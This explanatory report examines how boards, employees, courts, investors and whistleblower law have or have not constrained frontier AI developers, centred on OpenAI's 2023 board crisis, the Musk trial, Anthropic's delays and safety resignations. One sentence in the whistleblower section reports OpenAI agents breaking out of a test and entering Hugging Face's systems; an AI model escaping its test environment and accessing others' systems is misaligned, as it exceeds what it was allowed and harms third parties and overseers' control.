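# Whether corporate accountability has constrained frontier AI developers

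## What it means for an AI company to be held to account

A small number of private companies train the world's most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. People who work on AI policy call these companies frontier AI developers, and call a model a frontier model when its capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. A frontier model of 2023 is therefore an ordinary one now. Each company first decides for itself what to train, how to test it and when to release it. It then has to deal with the reactions of its directors, staff, investors and regulators, and of anyone who takes it to court.

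Those reactions matter to a larger dispute over who should build advanced AI. People can sue a company, vote out its directors, leak its documents and regulate it, and much of that would be harder to do to a classified government programme. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that companies with shareholders in many countries should develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) under rules that governments set. He argues that this creates "a kind of dual veto", because company and government both hold real power, and that it keeps the work inside civil society, with more transparency and legal constraint than in a project run by the security services. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single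 centralised project would face fewer outsiders with the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice.

Others want the state to take over AI companies, and some reject the premise outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) concede that both companies' governance structures in theory require them to put mission before profit, but say nobody really thinks they operate that way.

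The argument for keeping AI in companies needs evidence that the checks on companies work. A move to state control would lose something valuable if boards, courts and regulators have changed what developers do, but it would lose little if these checks have had little effect. Such evidence cannot settle the whole dispute, since even a weak check on a company might still be stronger than whatever replaced it, but without it nobody can estimate how much the move would lose.

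### Explanation and consequence

"Accountability" has a loose meaning, which benefits both companies and their critics. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more tightly. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, meaning whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition applies to companies with little change.

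This rules out several things that are often called accountability. Publishing a report gives a forum useful information, but does not by itself oblige anyone to answer questions. Consulting the public before a decision is also different, because an account covers what the actor has already done. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders and laws that direct conduct in advance. A government that orders a company to withdraw a product is exercising control. The order becomes part of an accountability relationship only if the company must also explain itself to someone who then judges the explanation.

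Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. He counts fines, damages, forced resignations and vetoes as sanctions, along with ruinous publicity, such as that which wrecked the career of the European commissioner Edith Cresson after allegations of nepotism. The forum need not impose the penalty itself, since an ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

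For AI companies, an accountability channel is a route by which someone outside a company's management can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. Answerability is weaker, because the company must explain a decision but the listener cannot punish the company or reverse the decision. Much of what developers now offer outsiders is only answerability. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. It also argues that a record of who approved a risky release provides answerability, but that the name is only decorative if the record cannot change anything.

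### Six channels

Six ways of holding a company to account recur in the history of frontier AI. A company's board can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to approve a plan. Staff can object, resign or take what they know to the press, and a company that depends on scarce researchers suffers when they leave. Legislators can write binding rules, and regulators can investigate and penalise companies that break them. Courts can award damages or forbid a course of action, and litigation can force a company to hand over internal documents. Investors can withhold money, sell their shares or vote against directors. Finally, others can judge a company by its own published promises, and a company that breaks one loses trust and may face a claim that it misled people.

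The most important promises here are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and what it will do when it finds them. It might tighten security, restrict use or call a halt. Because the company writes the framework, it can usually rewrite it. Unless a law or a contract attaches a penalty, a framework is closer to answerability than to accountability.

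Corporate form complicates the work of boards and investors. Several developers have chosen to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a Hamburg conference, Anthropic took this form in 2021 and OpenAI in October 2025, while xAI tried it for about a year and gave it up. Ordinary American company law already gives boards considerable latitude, as Bostrom points out, and a PBC's directors have even more room to turn down profit for the sake of safety. But the presentation notes that the form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". The other corporate duties it describes also leave companies considerable discretion. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, requires a board to monitor the risks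 most critical to the business, without specifying what the board should conclude about them. Securities law requires listed companies to be candid in their disclosures but does not regulate the substance of their decisions.

Public opinion is not on the list because it mostly acts through the other routes. Bostrom mentions that citizens can also act directly, such as by refusing to buy a company's products or to work for it. But the general public is not a forum that can summon anyone. Bovens also doubts that interest groups and citizen panels amount to full accountability, since they often have no power to judge or sanction.

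He also describes the "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation accountable to several forums faces several different standards of good conduct. This can be acute for AI developers, because investors may punish a delay that safety staff are asking for. A powerful channel of accountability can therefore push a company to release its models sooner.

### Testing whether a channel worked

For the argument about states and companies, a constraint is a change in a company's conduct that involves some loss to the company and would not have happened without the accountability channel. To identify one, it helps to ask whether the channel had the power to change what the company did, whether anyone used that power, whether the company lost something, and whether the change lasted.

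An organisation chart is a poor guide to who holds power. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory, which holds that organisations often adopt committees and procedures to look legitimate without changing their daily practice. A supervisor may be formally independent but unable to get the information needed to intervene.

The two accounts of accountability differ on whether a power to sanction must have been used or tested. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Both positions are reasonable, since Bovens is defining a relationship and Rosenbacke and colleagues are asking whether it would hold under pressure. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used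 its most drastic power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

How much a company gives up helps distinguish a real change of conduct from a gesture. Creating an advisory committee requires little sacrifice, but a company that gives up months of development time, revenue, or control over the company under pressure is probably responding to that pressure. It also matters whether the change lasts, since some are quickly reversed. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, for example, and he was back within days.

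### The counterfactual problem

Even a case that passes on all four points may not be a constraint, because the company might have done the same thing anyway. A recent decision by Anthropic illustrates this difficulty. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so Anthropic was postponing the creation of a model, not the release of a finished one. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

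At least three explanations fit these facts.

One possible explanation for Anthropic's delay in training its latest model is that management thought it wise. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He had already called for a slower pace across the industry in September. If this fully explains the delay, no accountability channel constrained the company.

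Another is outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic had once considered its closest ally. Amodei's September essay probably strengthened that criticism, since it gave people a public statement to hold him to.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive for the delay. It had listed its shares on the stock market only eleven days earlier, and the price jumped on news of the delay. Investors rewarded the company instead of penalizing it, and if the company expected this, the delay may not have been a sacrifice.

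Public evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is correct, and more than one may be true. It is also not yet clear how long the change will last. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The same uncertainty applies to an earlier case. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model named Claude Mythos Preview out of general release, citing its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In June it released a public version with safeguards, and a company executive attributed the timing to greater confidence in those safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's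 later article, *Behold Mythos!*, considers the staged release reasonable but reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of emphasizing the danger to persuade customers that it had the most powerful technology. Fear of lawsuits or new regulation could also have led to the same decision without leaving any evidence for outsiders to find.

Bovens observes that many actors anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their plans beforehand. For example, a company might drop a product feature on a lawyer's advice before anyone outside hears of it. This kind of deterrence may be the most common effect of liability law. Because it leaves no trace, a list of known cases will miss some real constraints. The list will also include some false ones, where a company gave in to a demand to do what it already planned to do. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

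Researchers in other fields handle the problem with comparison groups. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that when the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. Researchers use the peers to estimate what the British companies would have done without the rule. Frontier AI has no good comparison group because there are only a few developers, they differ greatly from one another, and a new law or a public scare tends to affect them all at once. That leaves evidence from individual cases. It is strongest when a company had publicly committed to a different course before the pressure began, when internal documents or sworn testimony record why it changed its mind, or when it returned to its old conduct once the pressure lifted.

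### Where the evidence comes from

Most of that evidence is American because most of the leading developers are, as are the courts and legislatures that have dealt with them. The evidence is most detailed for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has gone through a public board crisis, a contested restructuring and a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, each of which led to the release of documents or testimony. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains its models to follow and reports where the models depart from them.

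Other developers disclose much less. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes Meta as nearly silent outside its mandatory filings, which covered AI risk for 2025 in a single sentence, and says that xAI had published only a draft risk framework. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports more than either. Saeri and colleagues caution that even fuller disclosure would be an imperfect guide, because a company may manage risks it doesn't mention and fail to manage those it does. In their study of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, 85 per cent of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample, drawn in December 2025, did not include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private. The scarcity of documented cases at Meta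 or xAI is therefore weak evidence, either way, about how those companies respond to pressure.

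## The OpenAI board's failed removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving. OpenAI had set up the board to withstand investor pressure, so its failure to keep Altman out bears directly on how much any AI company's board can do.

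### A board with no investors on it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, including $38 million from Musk in its first years. Training larger models soon took more computing power than donors would pay for. Microsoft helped at first by discounting its cloud computing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft could not afford to continue once the bills grew and preferred a business it could invest in, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

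In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could profit from the subsidiary only up to a contractual limit, so people called it a capped-profit company.

Lawyers writing in LegalTech News soon after the crisis contrasted OpenAI's board with that of a typical start-up. A start-up's board usually consists of founders, representatives of the largest investors and perhaps one or two independent directors, so control broadly matches investment. OpenAI's six-member board had no investor representative, although Microsoft had invested $13 billion. OpenAI had also told investors in the subsidiary that its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

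On paper, this gave the directors more freedom than an ordinary board. They could turn down revenue for the sake of the mission, and shareholders could not vote them out, because a nonprofit has no owners. Directors of a public benefit corporation have less protection because shareholders normally elect them. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she had been cautiously optimistic about an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

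The freedom had legal limits because directors still owed duties of care and loyalty to the nonprofit. The lawyers in LegalTech News doubted that the law would let directors serve "all of humanity" while ignoring employees and investors. McCauley testified that the structure worked only if OpenAI's management kept the board informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any real communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

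### From dismissal to reinstatement

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, sat on the board and had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said in a 2025 deposition that this became feasible only after a series of departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

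*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They were Sutskever, McCauley, the AI researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The four had kept both out of their deliberations.

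The board told Altman of his removal the next day and then announced it publicly, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest.

Over the weekend, executives and prominent people in the industry publicly supported Altman, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online to call for his return. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and said the talks ended very quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According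 to the letter that employees later sent the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and the board replied that this "would be consistent with" the company's mission.

By Sunday evening Altman and Murati had begun exchanging text messages, 78 in all, which became evidence at the trial. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to compromise, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, he asked Murati how things were going, and she replied that they were going very badly. The directors wanted a different chief executive in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and issued a second statement standing by the dismissal, again without giving an example of what Altman had done.

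Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee into a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. More than 750 employees, over 90 per cent of the workforce, eventually signed a letter telling the directors to resign and threatening to accept the offer. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. He said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Monday. Murati cited his signature when she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

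On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

### What the directors did not control

The board kept its legal authority over OpenAI throughout the crisis. But if the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

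Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they had no other ready way to sell. Altman's dismissal halted the sale, and his return revived it. This gave employees a financial reason to sign the letter, though it can't explain every signature. Sutskever held a large stake, but he said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing it that weekend. At the trial, he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

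The employees' threat to leave was believable because they could keep their access to computing power. Researchers who resign from a frontier developer normally lose the machines they need for their work, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and could provide it to the same people in a new group led by Altman. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant that each would lose little by leaving, which made it much easier for hundreds of people to threaten to leave together.

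The board's lack of its own money had caused tension before the crisis. In a 2022 email that WIRED quotes, Nadella complained that Microsoft would lose $4 billion the following year and that it made no sense to spend so much "and not have control of destiny". The 2019 structure had deliberately denied investors that control, but in November 2023 Microsoft gained some influence over the board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might become directors if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. He described these interventions as suggestions, and OpenAI may have been free to ignore them, but it was in no position to offend the company that supplied its computers and had just offered jobs to its entire staff.

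### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to examine the dismissal. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. On 8 March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

According to the summary OpenAI published that day, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that they had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and had not foreseen that the decision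 would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last finding does not mean the dismissal was unjustified. A board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require dismissal, and few boards would wait until they had no choice. WilmerHale did not find that the directors had acted improperly, and it found that their public statement accurately recounted their reasons. This confirms that the directors sincerely believed Altman had been less than candid with them. The summary does not reveal whether WilmerHale agreed.

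OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders saw the judgement without the evidence behind it. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) pointed out that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust or how it had led to a dismissal. The committee was also in an awkward position because it belonged to a board formed through Altman's return, and a harsh verdict on him would have reopened the crisis. Still, Sutskever, who did not welcome the outcome, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

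Alongside the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created new board committees, including one on the company's mission. It also appointed three more directors with experience of running or advising large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced. The reforms may have improved the board's oversight, but they placed little burden on the company. The only decision that placed a heavy burden on it, Altman's dismissal, was reversed after four days.

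### What witnesses said under oath

Much of the missing evidence emerged through a lawsuit that Musk filed against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had betrayed a charitable mission and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He asked for $150 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman's removal from the company's leadership. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and Musk's lawyers used the November crisis to try to show that Altman could not be trusted.

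Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley said that the directors had come to doubt what he told them, and that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. Both women lost their board seats when Altman returned, which gave them a motive to defend the decision. But their accounts agree with those of two executives who had turned against the dismissal within days.

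Murati was one of them. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he had at times deceived her. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her example, in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She said his claim was false. She nevertheless described her concerns as entirely about management and said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

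Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By then he owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so damaging testimony about its chief executive went against his financial interest, although he had also founded a competing company. However, several of the accusations in his memo rest on Murati's word. He admitted in his deposition that he had taken the story about the safety review from her without checking it with the lawyer concerned, and that he had not spoken to any of the other people the memo named as witnesses.

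Altman rejected the description of him as dishonest and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Taylor, still OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

This testimony makes one of WilmerHale's findings look less reassuring than it did in 2024. The directors could have been unconcerned about the safety of OpenAI's products and still have doubted that Altman told the truth about safety procedures. For a board that relies on management for its information, his truthfulness may matter more. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that it needed none, a nonprofit board could not accept this even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that they had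 yet to prove, but the principle does not depend on either.

No court decided whether those facts were true. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, the Associated Press reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict form covered only timing, The Decoder (2026) reported, so the jurors did not rule on Musk's accusations. Musk called the outcome a technicality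 and said he would appeal.

Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled who was right in November 2023, because the case was about promises made to a donor. The lawsuit still forced Altman and his critics to explain themselves under oath, which neither the board's statements nor the WilmerHale summary had done. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI's leaders had to give an account, but the forum imposed no legal consequence. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told reporters that so much "dirty laundry" might hurt the reputations of those involved. But Altman kept his job, and OpenAI remained on course to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

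### Could a better-prepared board have won?

One interpretation of the crisis is that a board's formal powers have little effect when staff and investors unite against it. The lawyers in LegalTech News lean toward this view. They distinguish legal control, which the directors had, from actual power, which they think Altman had because of his following among employees, investors and others in Silicon Valley.

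The directors' own behaviour supports this. On the night before the letter went out, Murati warned Altman that it would make no difference, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". If she was right, they had already considered losing the staff and were prepared to accept it. They still gave way by Tuesday, so surprise at the threat of resignations was not the only reason.

Murati and Sutskever also signed the letter. They had supplied most of the case against Altman, so a fuller public explanation would have told them nothing new. Both said they feared for the company's survival. If that fear led them to sign, it could have led other employees to sign too, even those who found the accusations convincing.

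Another interpretation is that the removal failed because the directors prepared badly, and the evidence for this is strong. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. He also misjudged the employees he worked with every day, saying in his deposition that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Nadella, who called the directors "amateur city", said he never got a clear answer about what Altman had failed to disclose. Although the board had 52 pages of accusations, it gave the public a single vague sentence, so employees and investors had to guess at the rest, and Altman's supporters quickly offered their own version.

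Murati's conduct is the best evidence that the result was not inevitable. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and, according to Toner, was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless they could make the decision legitimate. Toner thought Murati could have made it legitimate herself by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati wanted to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in sharing the blame. But an interim leader who publicly defended the decision on Friday afternoon would have given employees a reason to wait, and the directors could have found out beforehand whether Murati was willing to defend it.

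The board could also have waited until employees had sold their shares, or talked to Microsoft first, but either step risked Altman hearing of the plan. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the independent directors by disappearing email because he feared leaks. Secrecy may have been the only way to reach a vote, but it left the board without allies afterwards.

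The 2026 trial provides some evidence that a more candid explanation alone would not have saved the board's decision. The public heard the accusations in detail from named witnesses under oath, and Altman remained in charge. The evidence is weak, however, because the directors in 2026 were mostly different people who had worked with Altman for two years and were satisfied with him. The company was also worth about ten times as much, which made any upheaval more expensive.

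Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances, mainly by securing the support of Murati, other senior staff and perhaps Microsoft before the announcement. Clearer wording in the announcement would have helped less. But a board that needs their agreement can remove a chief executive only when they are willing to see him go, whereas the 2019 structure was supposed to let OpenAI's directors act without investors' agreement.

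## Safety staff who resigned or spoke out

OpenAI employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave at once. Staff who object to a company's handling of safety are usually too few for such a threat to work, so they need other sources of influence.

Staff have some leverage because few people have trained a frontier model or know how to test one, and a developer with a bad reputation among them will struggle to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using this leverage on competitors. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is praising his own company's strategy and calls the practice only "X", but the mechanism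 is plausible in a field where a handful of employers compete for the same people.

Researchers know things outsiders do not, such as which tests a model failed and who overruled a warning. They can raise a problem with management, or they can leave and perhaps go public. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and management then hears fewer complaints.

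### Early departures from OpenAI and Google

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research until December 2020, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic the following year. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI did not visibly change its plans to keep them. The departures mattered more later, when OpenAI's remaining safety researchers had a well-funded competitor to move to.

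Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, became public in December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. In November, managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to arrange a departure date if Google refused them. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

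Google then promised to change how it reviewed research papers and handled departures. These were internal procedures that it could interpret as it liked, and it went on building larger language models. Google removed both leaders of the team but failed to suppress the argument. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most cited criticisms of such models.

The next important departures at OpenAI came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They led the Superalignment team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI had pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Sutskever left on friendly terms and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have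 taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that week and moved its remaining members into other groups.

Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August 2024, after questions from US senators, Altman said OpenAI would devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This was easier to satisfy than the original pledge, because work on an ordinary content filter could count as a safety effort and OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check the total. The resignations drew attention to the broken promise but did not get the Superalignment team the computing resources it had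 been promised.

### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

A few days after Leike resigned, OpenAI made a concession that is much easier to document.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. The units vested over time. In most companies, employees own vested equity for good, but OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone who left and did not sign a release within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and many former employees could not reveal that the promise existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff turned their units into cash, so those who kept their units might still get no money for them.

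Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the agreement's terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature.

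Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would also give former employees the same access to share sales as current ones.

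This nearly meets the test for a constraint. Publicity put pressure on OpenAI because the company was competing for researchers who would one day leave and want to keep what they had earned. OpenAI gave up control over what its former staff could say, which it had gone to some trouble to obtain, although the concession cost it little money. The change also lasted long enough for former staff to use it, as twelve of them did in April 2025 when they filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit to oppose OpenAI's plans to restructure.

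Altman said that OpenAI had been revising its exit paperwork for about a month before Vox published the terms. If so, the company might have dropped the clause for future leavers without any press coverage. But new paperwork would not have released the people who had already signed, and OpenAI contacted them only after the Vox story. Publicity is by far the most likely reason it released them.

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Neither company had to change how it trained or released models, but more people became free to talk about it.

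### Warnings about risks that are legal

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

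Other OpenAI insiders filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), The Washington Post reported in July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive any reward for doing so. SEC rules bar anyone, including private companies, from impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed the terms restricting criticism. The complaint cannot have caused OpenAI's concession in May, because it came later. Even a successful complaint would mainly have protected reports of securities violations rather than warnings that a model was dangerous.

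Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, illustrate the gap with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. A civil servant building AI might therefore have more protection for such a warning than a researcher at OpenAI, though the Act excludes the main intelligence agencies and does not protect leaks of classified information to the press.

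Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied discriminating. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without access to the company's internal deliberations, and neither can colleagues who are considering a complaint.

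California has filled part of the gap in whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by academics whom Governor Newsom had asked to advise the state, recommended clear whistleblower protections as one way to learn more about companies that disclose little. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53. According to the law firm Steptoe, to be protected an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that they have information about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports and their responses with directors and officers at least quarterly. A worker who suffers retaliation, or whose employer unlawfully restricts reporting, can sue for a court order and legal fees. Once the worker has made an initial case, the developer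 must prove that it acted properly.

The quarterly reports could matter a good deal, because OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that management told them too little. But SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to authorities and to people inside the company, not to journalists. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who trains models and notices a smaller danger may have no claim.

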